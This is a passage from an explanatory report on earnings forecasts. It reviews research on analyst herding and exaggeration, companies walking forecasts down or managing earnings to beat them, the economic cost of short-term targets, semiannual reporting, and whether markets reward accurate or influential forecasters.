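Judging people on more forecasts would solve this. With a hundred companies, a guesser would need to make fewer than 25 mistakes to win, and the chance of that is less than one in a million. But the average analyst follows only about nine companies in a year, so a single year's record is much closer to the small contest.

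Honest forecasters have a reason to exaggerate too. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, imagine that every forecaster in a competition believes an event has a 90% chance. If they all report 90%, they tie. One who reports 95% instead wins outright if the event happens, and so expects to win nine times in ten.

Exaggeration can have benefits for people who use the forecasts. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) describes a computer simulation that rewarded artificial forecasters more for being right when most others were wrong. Individual forecasters were less accurate than when they were rewarded simply for accuracy, but the majority view was more accurate because the forecasters drew on different evidence. When forecasters could copy successful rivals, the majority view became less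 accurate.

### Promotions and dismissals

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tested what brokerages reward, using the forecasts and job moves of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they treated a move to one of the ten most prestigious brokerages as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. They ranked each forecast's accuracy against other forecasts for the same company and averaged each analyst's results over three years. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the consensus.

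| Analysts, compared with others | Demotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 62% more likely | 52% less likely |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% less likely (uncertain) | 41% more likely |
| Most optimistic tenth | 38% less likely | 90% more likely |
| Least optimistic tenth | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The estimates for optimism control for accuracy. Optimists were somewhat less accurate than others, since the consensus was usually too high. The percentages make the changes look bigger than they were because promotion was rare. In a typical year, only 2.7% of experienced analysts outside the top brokerages won promotion, compared with about 5% of the most optimistic tenth. The estimates are based on roughly 150 demotions and 170 promotions, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

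An analyst's average error predicted job moves only when it was compared with other analysts' errors. The comparison is sensible because some companies are harder to forecast than others, but it makes the job resemble a contest. One outstanding success also slightly improved an analyst's chance of promotion, beyond what average accuracy would predict, and had little effect on the chance of demotion. This kind of reward makes risky forecasts attractive.

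Hong and Kubik argue that brokerages reward optimistic analysts because optimism helps to sell shares, which earns trading commissions and wins business from companies that want to issue stock. Two further results support this explanation. Inaccuracy hurt analysts' careers less when they covered companies their own brokerage had taken public, though the evidence for this is weaker. It also hurt them less during the boom of the late 1990s, when being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly risk of demotion by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points earlier.

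Companies may also give friendly analysts better information. Ke and Yu (2006) found a pattern of biased forecasts whether or not the brokerage had an investment bank, and they favour this explanation for it. Under either explanation, the analyst benefits from pleasing somebody, and the forecast need not affect the company's profits.

Clients can prefer a less accurate analyst if that analyst's errors are consistent. An analyst whose forecasts are always three cents too low is more useful than one whose forecasts are off by two cents in an unpredictable direction, because clients can add the three cents back. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* reports that analysts deliberately forecast low to keep their errors consistent, and that they benefit more from this where institutional investors have a larger presence.

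Most of the evidence that analysts gain by agreeing with others comes from the start of their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that brokerages were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts. The same was true for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. This looks like waiting to hear what others say, as the reputational models predict, although staying close to the consensus isn't always herding.

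### Copying, or reading the same news?

When a company announces good results, many analysts raise their forecasts in the same week. They may be copying one another, or they may all have read the announcement. In *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (Emory Business, 2011), Narasimhan Jegadeesh separates these two explanations and adds that only imitation responds to incentives to conform.

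An analyst's distance from the consensus doesn't show whether they are herding or exaggerating, because it also depends on how good their information is. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, treat a forecast as a weighted average of the consensus and the analyst's own evidence. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and two analysts each have evidence pointing to $1.20. The first has weak evidence that deserves a weight of 20%, so an honest forecast would be $1.04. The second has strong evidence that deserves 80%, so an honest forecast would be $1.16. If the first publishes $1.08 and the second $1.12, the first is exaggerating and the second is herding, even though the second is further from the consensus.

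Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, got around this by checking whether actual earnings fell above or below the forecast. If analysts publish their best estimates, their forecasts should be too high about as often as they are too low. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is $1.10 when the consensus is $1.00. If the analyst moves the forecast toward the consensus and publishes $1.05, earnings will come in above it more than half the time. If the analyst exaggerates the difference from the consensus and publishes $1.20, earnings will come in below it more than half the time.

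The test measures how often forecasts above the consensus were too high and how often forecasts below it were too low, then averages the two rates. An average of 50% indicates honest forecasts, a lower one indicates herding, and a higher one indicates exaggeration, which researchers call anti-herding. Shared information does not distort the result, because analysts who honestly reach the same estimate have no predictable error to correct. A shared surprise does not distort it either. An unexpected recession might make 65% of the forecasts above the consensus too high, but then only about 35% of those below it would be too low, so the average would still be about 50%.

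With this test, Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts anti-herd. In Germany, Naujoks and colleagues found a rate of about 60% for 1994 to 2005. Exaggeration was stronger where more analysts followed a company, which is consistent with the contest models. Analysts exaggerated even about technology companies on the Neuer Markt, a German stock exchange segment, during the dot-com bubble, when the popular view was that they were following the crowd.

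Chen and Jiang reached a similar result with 1.37 million American forecasts, and the details fit the career evidence well. Analysts gave too much weight to their own evidence when it was more favorable than the consensus. They did this less when it was less favorable, and sometimes gave it too little weight.

Chen and Jiang's results also help reconcile the test with the evidence that brokerages dismiss bold beginners. Analysts weighted their evidence more correctly early in their careers than later, so the pressure on beginners may make them exaggerate less without making them copy others. Chen and Jiang also found that more able analysts tended to be further from the consensus. Similarly, Clement and Tse (2005) found in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* that analysts with better records were bolder. If the same is true of beginners, brokerages that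 dismiss the bold ones lose some of their better forecasters.

Overconfident analysts would also put too much weight on their own evidence, even if they ignored their careers. Chen and Jiang think incentives matter more, because analysts exaggerated more about heavily traded stocks, where commissions are higher. Analysts also gave good news more weight when their employer was going to handle the company's next share issue. Overconfidence alone would not obviously produce either pattern.

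Another weakness of the test, and a more important one for self-fulfilling forecasts, is that it assumes forecasts do not affect the earnings a company reports. If managers adjust their accounts to match the consensus, an honest forecast above the consensus will turn out too high more often than it otherwise would, and the analyst will seem to have exaggerated. Some of the apparent anti-herding could come from these adjustments.

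Results from other fields are mixed. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found that forecasters anti-herded, or moved their forecasts away from the consensus, in most industrial economies but herded in a group of emerging ones. *Forecasting US car sales and car registrations in Japan* reports that car-market forecasters anti-herd on the whole, and that those who herd are more accurate.

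Whether forecasters appear to herd can depend on the test used. Allayioti and Garratt (2026), in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine currencies between 1995 and 2024. When they tested whether forecasters revised towards the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding, but only 44% did when they used an earlier consensus. The current consensus probably reflects news that everybody has just received, so forecasters can move towards it without copying each other. Their other tests gave more support to anti-herding than to herding, though they attribute much of the disagreement among forecasters to different views and noise.

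Recommendations to buy or sell a stock may differ from earnings forecasts. Naujoks and colleagues cite studies by Ivo Welch and by Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim that found signs of herding in recommendations. A company later publishes its actual earnings but not the correct recommendation, so an analyst risks less by following the crowd when recommending a stock. Without a correct answer to compare against, it is also harder to rule out that analysts agree because they share the same information.

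### What happens when a competitor disappears

Companies usually like optimistic forecasts from the analysts who follow them, so competition could make analysts either more honest or more eager to please. To test this, Hong and Kacperczyk used brokerage mergers as a natural experiment. When two brokerages that follow the same stock merge, they seldom keep both analysts, so fewer analysts cover it. They found fifteen such mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks, and compared those stocks with others of similar size, price history and analyst coverage.

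The affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price, although the companies' actual earnings did not change. For a $40 share, the increase is 6 cents on top of a typical overestimate of about $1.08. The increase was modest on average but much larger for stocks that had five or fewer analysts. Analysts at other brokerages also became more optimistic, so the merged brokerages' choice of which analyst to keep does not fully explain the change.

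An ordinary comparison of stocks with many and few analysts would have largely missed this, because in that comparison losing an analyst appears to add at most 0.02% of the share price to the bias. Analysts tend to follow companies they already like, so a popular stock attracts both more competition, which reduces the bias, and more optimism, which increases it, and the two effects partly cancel out.

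Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that one independent analyst can force the others to be honest. Their example is Meredith Whitney, then little known, who warned in October 2007 that Citigroup might go bankrupt because of its subprime mortgages. Other analysts soon reported the same problems, and Whitney became famous enough to start an advisory business. A company that wants to suppress bad news has to win over every analyst, and an analyst gains most from reporting the news when all the others are silent. But the example doesn't fit the theory perfectly, because more than twenty analysts already covered Citigroup and their competition hadn't produced the warning sooner.

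Losing a competitor made analysts more biased, whereas company credit ratings seem to have become less informative as competition from Fitch grew. The number of competitors can't explain the difference, because three agencies dominate the ratings market and competition among analysts helped most where there were five or fewer.

Who pays is a better explanation. Bond issuers pay rating agencies directly, whereas brokerages pay analysts out of investors' trading commissions and companies' fees. Hong and Kubik's finding that inaccuracy harmed analysts less when they covered their own brokerage's clients supports this explanation, because an analyst's position then most resembles a rating agency's.

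How soon errors show probably also matters. An earnings forecast can be checked against the actual figure within a year or so, but a bond can take a decade to default. Chen and Jiang found that analysts weighted their information more correctly as the earnings announcement approached, when readers were more likely to remember a mistake.

Who chooses the forecaster matters less. The ratings that seemed to deteriorate came from S&P and Moody's, and American companies could not suppress those any more than they can stop an unwelcome analyst from publishing. Issuers of structured debt, however, can drop an unwelcome rating. The contrast between the analyst and ratings markets may also be smaller than it looks, because the evidence on Fitch is disputed and did not come from a natural experiment as clean as the mergers.

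### Effects on prices and companies

Analysts who agree can lead investors astray, whether or not the analysts copied one another. *Analyst Recommendations, Mutual Fund Herding, and Overreaction in Stock Prices (2020)* examined American mutual funds between 1994 and 2006. Funds tended to buy or sell together after analysts changed their recommendations, especially when the analysts were nearly unanimous. Stocks that funds sold heavily after downgrades at first did worse than similar stocks, then did better, which suggests that the selling had pushed prices too low. This is evidence that fund managers herd and that analysts influence prices, but not that analysts herd, since they may all have had good reasons for the downgrade.

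Effects on company decisions are harder to isolate. To measure how herding affects a company's investment, for instance, researchers would need something that changed how much analysts copy one another without changing their information. A brokerage merger isn't suitable, because it removes an analyst's information along with the competition. Managers also respond to the consensus regardless of how analysts arrived at it.

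If analysts use the same AI system to read company reports, their forecasts could become more alike even if none of them wants to conform. Suppose twenty analysts each have a typical error of 10 cents. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average forecast is 2.2 cents. If half of the variance in each analyst's error came from a shared AI system, the average's typical error would be 7.2 cents. Each analyst's typical error would then have to fall from 10 cents to about 3 for the average to be as accurate as before.

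Bernhardt and colleagues' test would not detect this change, because every analyst could still be publishing an honest best estimate. A better test would be possible if a brokerage gave the system to some of its analysts a year before the rest. Researchers could then see whether the analysts who had it made smaller errors, and whether they made the same errors more often.

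## How do companies and analysts make earnings forecasts come true?

Managers can make sure that a company meets its earnings forecast by talking the forecast down to a figure they already expect to reach, or by raising the reported profit to match the forecast. Only the second method makes the forecast self-fulfilling, because it changes the profit, and managers sometimes do it by cutting research, investment or jobs. There is good evidence that companies use both methods, but the cost to the wider economy is much less certain.

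### A quarter at an invented company

A hypothetical toolmaker has 100 million shares, trading at $80 each. At the start of the quarter, the consensus forecast is for earnings of $1.05 a share. Six weeks later, the finance chief sees that profit is heading for $97.4 million, or 97.4 cents a share. The company publishes its own profit forecast, called earnings guidance, of 96 to 99 cents a share. The shares drop to $77, analysts cut their forecasts, and the consensus settles at 98 cents.

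Companies report earnings to the nearest cent, so the toolmaker is now on course to report 97 cents a share, one cent below the consensus. The finance chief postpones $2 million of research until the next quarter. After tax at 20%, this adds 1.6 cents a share. The company reports 99 cents, one cent above the consensus, and the shares rise to $79.

A company's profit can be 6 cents below what analysts expected three months earlier and still beat their final forecast, so the last news investors hear is good. In *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (2002), Eli Bartov, Dan Givoly and Carla Hayn tested whether this sequence raises share returns. They compared companies whose profits differed from the early forecasts by similar amounts. Those that met or beat the final forecast had higher returns over the whole quarter, including the period when forecasts were falling. A somewhat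 smaller benefit remained when a company seemed to have managed analysts' forecasts or its own profit.

Bartov and colleagues also found that the reward predicted better performance later. Narrowly beating a forecast therefore gives investors some real information about a company, so they aren't necessarily being fooled when they reward it.

### Moving the forecast

Analysts' earnings forecasts often start too high and fall as the announcement approaches, ending at a level the company can beat. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, found that this was more common where the company or its insiders sold shares afterwards. A company about to issue new shares gains from a high price just after its results, and so do executives who plan to sell their own. Many companies forbid their executives to trade from around the end of a quarter until the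 results are announced, so they become free to sell just after the company has beaten the forecast.

The pattern should reverse when a company wants a low share price. Teoh, Chang and Zhang (2009) considered companies that guide forecasts upward and then deliberately miss them, which could suit a company planning to buy back its own shares.

Honest correction could explain part of the fall in forecasts, because analysts start out too optimistic and managers, who know more, guide them down. But it does not explain why forecasts end up too low, since honest guidance would stop at the best estimate. The evidence on share sales also has a weakness, because researchers inferred what managers intended from what they did later. Some executives may have sold only because an unexpectedly good result had raised the share price.

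Controlled experiments avoid this problem. LeCompte's *The Quarterly Earnings Forecast Walk-Down* summarises experiments with two groups of professional analysts, one of 47 and one of 34. Their forecasts moved from optimistic to pessimistic over the reporting period, and a good relationship with the company's managers strengthened both the early optimism and the late pessimism. Liking the company would not explain the late pessimism. The analysts seem to have understood that managers want high expectations for the distant future and low ones for earnings that are about to be announced.

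Companies can offer analysts favours in return. For example, managers choose who may ask questions on the conference call that follows their results. William Mayew found in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to be allowed to ask a question. American fair-disclosure rules forbid managers to give important information privately to favoured analysts, but don't require them to take questions from critical ones.

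A company can do an analyst a larger favour by giving business to the analyst's employer. Feng and McVay (2010) studied how analysts revise short-term forecasts after a company issues guidance. When an analyst's bank had a chance of winning work from the company, for example before a share offering, the analyst gave the guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified. This made the forecasts less accurate, but on average these analysts' banks went on to win the underwriting business, the job of selling the new shares.

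This comes close to evidence that a forecaster can gain business by changing an outcome, since an analyst who accepts low guidance helps the company beat the analyst's forecast. But the analyst changes only the gap between profit and forecast, because the company earns the same profit whatever the analyst writes. The company may also be rewarding friendliness in general, or the bank may already have been close to the company, which would explain both why the analyst followed the guidance and why the bank later got the contract.

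### Moving the result

If companies left their results alone and forecasters did their best, about as many companies would miss forecasts by a cent as beat them by a cent. François Degeorge, Jayendu Patel and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (1999), using quarterly results of American companies from 1974 to 1996. Too few companies fell just short of analysts' forecasts, and too many met or narrowly beat them.

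Guidance alone could explain that pattern, since lowering the forecast turns a narrow miss into a narrow beat just as raising the profit does. But Degeorge and colleagues found similar gaps just below two other thresholds, zero profit and the previous year's profit. Companies can't change those thresholds by talking to analysts, and the gap was largest at zero, so some companies must have been adjusting the profit they reported, or trying harder when they were close to a loss.

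Earnings management means raising or lowering reported profit to reach a chosen figure. Some methods only change the accounts. A company might assume that fewer customers will fail to pay, which raises this year's profit but lowers a later year's if the assumption proves wrong. Other methods change the business, such as postponing repairs or offering discounts in the last week of the quarter to bring sales forward. According to research by Bartov and Daniel Cohen that Teoh and colleagues cite, companies seeking to meet forecasts use guidance more widely than earnings management.

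Many executives say they would change how they run the business to meet an earnings target. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). If their company looked likely to miss a target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. Far fewer admitted that they would alter accounting assumptions. These answers are about a hypothetical quarter, so they don't measure how often companies cut spending or delay projects to meet targets, but executives have little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look short-sighted.

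### The expensive cent

A company can also raise earnings per share without earning more, by buying back shares so that the same profit is divided among fewer of them. The toolmaker has earned 97.4 cents a share and needs 97.5, which rounds to 98, to meet the consensus. Ignoring interest on the money spent, it could close the gap by buying about 103,000 shares at the start of the quarter, for roughly $8 million. Going from exactly 97 cents to a full 98 would have required buying over a million shares, for more than $80 million.

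Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, used this arithmetic to find out what companies give up under pressure to meet a forecast. They calculated what each company's earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared companies that would have missed the consensus by a few cents with those that would have beaten it by a few cents. A difference of a few cents is partly luck, so the two groups should be similar in most other ways.

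The companies that were about to narrowly miss the forecast were much more likely to buy back enough shares to raise their earnings per share. Over the following four quarters, they reduced investment and employment relative to the others, and their cash holdings fell. Almeida and his co-authors conclude that managers were willing to give up investment and jobs to meet a forecast.

Their estimates of the buyback's own effect assume that being about to miss the earnings target affects a company's investment only through the buyback. That is doubtful, because the survey suggests that such a company would also cut spending directly. This matters for the debate about buybacks but much less for the effect of forecasts, since the target would have caused the cuts either way. A more serious concern is that some companies will already have managed their earnings by other means before buying any shares.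 Those companies would be in the comparison group, which may therefore not be as unaffected by the target as the method requires.

Buybacks also account for only a small part of the surplus of narrow beats, because few of them add more than a cent to quarterly earnings per share. But the study shows clearly how companies behave under pressure, and the pressure probably has similar effects when managers relieve it in other ways.

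Executive pay seems to be part of the reason. According to a research summary from the American Accounting Association, companies with more passive investors, such as index funds, bought back more shares, which often let them just meet their forecasts. This was significantly more likely when executives' pay included shares that depended on performance. These companies later tended to employ fewer people and invest less, though this compares different kinds of company, so it is less clear evidence of cause.

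### What short-term targets cost the economy

The damage to the economy may be smaller than the damage at companies near the threshold, because companies may do postponed research a few months later and rivals may hire the engineers they let go. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) built a model to estimate how much of the damage remains.

He started with two facts from the data. Companies that just met analysts' forecasts increased research spending more slowly than companies that just missed, and later produced less innovation. Managers of companies that just missed were paid less. Equitable Growth's *The potential costs of “short-termism” to U.S. economic growth* gives figures from an early draft. In that draft, research spending grew 2.5% more slowly at companies that just met the forecast, and chief executives lost about 7% of their total pay after a miss.

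In Terry's model, managers choose how much to spend on research and how far to manipulate the accounts, knowing they will be penalized if profit falls short of the analysts' forecast. Research lowers profit now but raises productivity later. The analysts allow for these incentives, so their forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the profit they expect once managers have responded to it. Terry set the model's unknown quantities so that its simulated companies behaved like the real ones, then compared the resulting economy with one in which managers felt no pressure to meet forecasts.

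The pressure reduced economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and social welfare by about 1%. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would be about 1% smaller after twenty years. Yet it raised the average company's value by about 1%, because managers in the model don't fully share their shareholders' interests, and having to meet a target limits the harm they can do.

The two results fit together because a company doesn't keep all the benefits of its research. Other companies learn from it and build on it, so a cut that hurts shareholders only a little can hurt society much more. The practice may last because, if Terry is right, shareholders gain from punishing missed forecasts, and no company has much reason to stop on its own.

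The growth figure is less certain than the facts it is based on. Managers partly choose whether their company lands just above or just below a forecast, so comparing the two groups does not isolate the effect of the target. The causal estimate therefore comes from the model, and a different assumption about what managers would do without targets would change the total. A loss of 0.05 points a year is also far too small to detect in national statistics.

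### Effort, discipline or waste

Some of what looks like manipulation could be honest work. A sales team that is slightly behind at the end of a quarter may make extra calls, and a plant manager may deal with a wasteful supplier. Such efforts would leave unusually few results just below the threshold and unusually many just above it, but they would also make the company better off.

If effort explained most narrow successes, companies that just crossed a threshold should do at least as well afterwards as similar companies. Degeorge and colleagues found that they did worse, as one would expect if they had shifted profit from later periods. But Bartov and colleagues found better later performance, which suggests effort. Some companies probably succeed narrowly through effort and others by shifting profit, and investors cannot easily tell which from the result alone.

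The argument that forecasts discipline managers is harder to dismiss, because total spending looks the same whether a manager meets a forecast by cutting a good research project or a vanity project. Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues tested it by tracking productivity at companies under pressure to buy back shares. If the pressure removed waste, companies should have cut at their least productive plants. Instead, they cut at productive and unproductive plants alike, and their productivity later fell. This is evidence against the idea that these cuts removed waste, although a target might still improve managers' behaviour in the many quarters when the company isn't about to miss it.

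Results for innovation are less settled, and *Innovation Under Pressure* describes the research on short-term pressure as mixed. The broad trend also gives little cause for alarm. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming More Short-Term Oriented* notes that research spending by American companies was at a record high and that share prices were high relative to earnings, which suggests that investors were willing to wait for profits. Fortune (2025) makes a similar point about Amazon, Google and Meta, which report every quarter and spend billions on long-term projects. But these companies are weak evidence about others, because they are profitable enough that they can usually meet a forecast without cutting research, whereas the studies of narrow misses concern companies that were a cent short.

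### Companies that stopped giving guidance

*To Guide or Not to Guide?* (2010), by Joel Houston, Baruch Lev and Jennifer Wu Tucker, found no appreciable increase in long-term investment at companies that stopped giving guidance. If guidance had kept managers focused on the next quarter, investment should have risen. Analysts' forecasts became less accurate and varied more, fewer analysts followed the companies, and the companies did not replace the guidance with other information about their future.

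Shuping Chen, Dawn Matsumoto and Rajgopal also found in *Is Silence Golden?* (2011) that analysts made larger errors and disagreed more after companies stopped giving guidance. They found no fall in the number of analysts and no change in how much share prices fluctuated. Share prices fell on average in the three days around a company's public announcement that it would stop giving guidance.

Both studies found that the companies that stopped giving guidance had been doing badly. Many probably stopped because they had no good news to give, and a company in trouble is unlikely to start investing more, with or without guidance. Investors may also have sold the shares because the companies were in trouble. The results are a fair warning that ending guidance does not solve the problem by itself, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if a healthy company stopped, or if all companies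 did.

Analysts also kept publishing forecasts after companies stopped giving guidance, so managers still had targets to meet. They had less control over those forecasts, and a manager who can no longer influence the forecast can only try to change the result.

### Reporting every six months

A more drastic idea is to publish results less often. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting public companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. They would still publish an annual report. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026) presents the option as a way to encourage companies to go public and stay public.

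The proposal had not become a rule by late November 2026. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published at that time, reports that several Wharton professors think the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Of the comment letters that people and organisations filed individually, about 99% opposed the proposal, according to Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The commissioners still have to vote on a final version. The three sitting commissioners, all Republicans, appear to have the votes to approve one, possibly with changes, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins*.

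The savings would be modest for most companies. The SEC cites a 2019 survey by the Nasdaq stock exchange in which the median company spent $75,000 on each quarterly report, or about $95,600 in late-2025 dollars. Two fewer reports would save at most about $190,000 a year. Audit costs could also fall. When Israel let small listed companies switch to half-yearly reports, those that switched paid 16% less for their audits. A Canadian comparison implies a saving of about 12%.

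The effect on short-term behaviour is less clear. The most direct evidence comes from Britain, which required listed companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014. Barely 10% of companies stopped publishing them once the requirement ended, according to AJ Bell Investcentre, which cites a 2017 study from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. That study, *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* by Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Rajgopal, found that introducing the requirement made little difference to how much companies invested, as did dropping it.

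Other evidence suggests that reporting frequency does matter. Jürgen Ernstberger and co-authors, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), found that companies in the European Union more often changed business decisions to improve short-term results once they had to report quarterly. In the United States, companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), found that investment fell substantially after these companies began reporting more often.

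The difference may lie in what companies had to publish. American companies were publishing quarterly earnings, while a British quarterly update could be a few lines of description with no profit figure for analysts to set a target for. If this explains the difference, the British experience is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies stopped announcing quarterly profits.

Many companies might keep announcing quarterly earnings even if the proposal let them file two fewer formal reports a year. American companies usually announce these earnings in a press release, which the law does not require, and share prices react more to that release than to the formal report that follows. The proposal would leave companies free to continue these releases, and the SEC has asked whether they would. Lenders and the banks that underwrite share offerings often want quarterly figures as well.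 Companies could therefore still give guidance and face a consensus forecast every quarter, which they could miss by a cent.

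## Does market selection favour accurate forecasters or influential ones?

Markets can reward influence as well as accuracy when a forecast can change the event it concerns. In principle, competition should weed out bad forecasters. Investors who believe wrong forecasts lose money to investors who don't, so over time the money should end up with the people who forecast best. Economists have proved versions of this argument, but their proofs assume that forecasts can't change events. There is far more theory than evidence about how often markets reward influence.

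### The argument that accuracy wins

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that businesses need not know how to maximise profits for competition to work, because those that make profits, through skill or luck, survive and the rest disappear. Milton Friedman made a stronger version famous in 1953, comparing the process to natural selection. Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasting in 1964, arguing that traders who predict share prices better than others grow richer, so their forecasts carry more weight and move prices closer to true values. Blume and Easley trace this history in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) and repeat Alchian's warning that selection works only among those who compete, so "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

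A simplified version of a model in Blume and Easley's *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) shows how the process works. Two people with $100 each bet repeatedly on an event that has a 70% chance of happening. One correctly believes the chance is 70%, and the other thinks it is 50%. In each round they stake all their money, dividing it between the two outcomes according to their beliefs, and then split the pot in proportion to what each staked on the outcome that occurred. The accurate bettor puts $70 on the event and $30 against it, while the mistaken one puts $50 on each. If the event happens, the accurate bettor collects $117 and the mistaken one $83. If it doesn't, they collect $75 and $125.

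The mistaken bettor wins quite often, but after 50 rounds in which the event happens 35 times, the accurate bettor has 98% of the money. The betting odds average the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so they start at 60% and end close to the correct 70%, although neither bettor ever changes their mind. Blume and Easley point out that wealth moves between the bettors exactly as a statistician's confidence would move between two rival theories.

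In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) proved a more general result, in which traders also choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out those who don't. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that the argument holds widely in economies with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome.

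### What the argument needs

The traders have to be equally patient because saving matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

survival index = log *β* − *D*

In the betting example, *β* is the share of wealth that a bettor saves for the next round. *D* measures how far the bettor's beliefs are from the truth. It is zero for a bettor who has the odds right and 0.082 for the bettor who believes 50%. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses practically everything. Suppose the mistaken bettor spends 1% of their wealth each round and the accurate one spends 10%. The mistaken bettor's index is then −0.092 and the accurate bettor's is −0.105, so the mistaken bettor eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

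Accurate traders can also lose to inaccurate ones if markets are incomplete. When overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset, accurate traders may decide that saving is a bad deal and spend more of their money now. That is the right choice for them, but it shrinks their share of the market until only the optimists are left.

Selection also takes time. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market where new people keep entering and old ones die, so the most accurate traders don't live long enough to get rich. The richest people are those whose bold bets happened to succeed. Small differences in accuracy take especially long to show. If the mistaken bettor believed 68% instead of 50%, the accurate one would typically need nearly 2,400 rounds to win 90% of the money. A stock analyst who makes quarterly forecasts for nine companies would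 take about 65 years to make that many. In one simulation in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), a bettor who could never learn the true odds still held half the wealth about half the time in the later stages, against a bettor who eventually learned them.

Even where all these conditions hold, the results apply to people who bet their own money. Rating agencies and auditors earn fees, so a wrong forecast hurts them only if clients or regulators notice and care. The theorems are therefore not evidence that competition keeps such firms accurate.

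### Beliefs that pay because people act on them

The models above assume that people's beliefs don't affect the chance of the event happening. *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors* (Hirshleifer, Subrahmanyam and Titman, 2002) drops that assumption and finds that mistaken investors can make money.

Their model has two companies whose products go together, such as a computer maker and a software company. Some investors become enthusiastic about the computer maker for a reason unrelated to its business, and their buying raises its share price. The software company can't tell whether the rise reflects real information about demand, so it invests more. Better software helps the computer maker sell more computers, which raises its profits.

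Enthusiasts who buy early make money when others reach the same mistaken view and push the price higher, while those who buy late lose money on average. As a group, they make money on average because the effect on the company's profits makes part of the price rise permanent. Without that effect, the price would fall back and the group would lose money. In the model, the enthusiasts make these gains without understanding how they arise, and in some conditions they earn more than investors with accurate information.

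The investors profit because their belief changed the outcome, which makes this a clear theoretical case of the link between influence and reward. The effect is harmful overall, because companies invest in the wrong things and are worth less on average. But the result depends on other investors being unable to foresee the fad, and the model cannot show how common such fads are.

Accurate forecasters can also lose money because they are influential. For example, a trader might discover that a planned takeover would reduce a company's share price from $50 to $45, and bet on a fall. If the selling lowers the price and alerts the managers, they may cancel the takeover. The company benefits, but its shares recover and the trader loses money. *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*, by Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, shows that when managers learn from share prices in this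 way, trading on good news becomes more profitable and trading on bad news less so. Investors may then avoid trading on bad news, so prices take longer to reflect it.

### A market can change although no adviser does

Advisers who don't bet are still subject to selection, because clients can leave them. Suppose bold and cautious advisers start with 1,000 clients each. Every quarter the bold advisers keep 95% of their clients and the cautious ones keep 90%, and those who leave stop buying advice. After 20 quarters, the bold advisers have 358 clients and the cautious ones 122. The bold advisers' share of the remaining clients has grown from half to about 75%.

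The typical client now gets bolder advice than five years earlier, even though no adviser has learned anything or changed their advice. New clients wouldn't change each kind of adviser's share of clients if they chose in proportion to the current shares, for example by asking a friend. But if everyone who left one kind of adviser went to the other, the bold advisers' share would level off at two-thirds.

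The calculation is the same whatever makes clients stay. Bold advisers may be more accurate or more enjoyable to listen to. They may also persuade clients to act in ways that make their forecasts come true, and so seem more accurate than they would have been without that influence. We can't tell from market shares which of these explanations applies, so a popular adviser is not necessarily a good forecaster or an influential one.

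### Accuracy scores also reward influence

Clients who judged forecasters purely on their accuracy would still give influential ones an advantage. The squared-error score used in earlier examples is also called the Brier score. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster says so, the squared error is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't. The expected penalty is therefore

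*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

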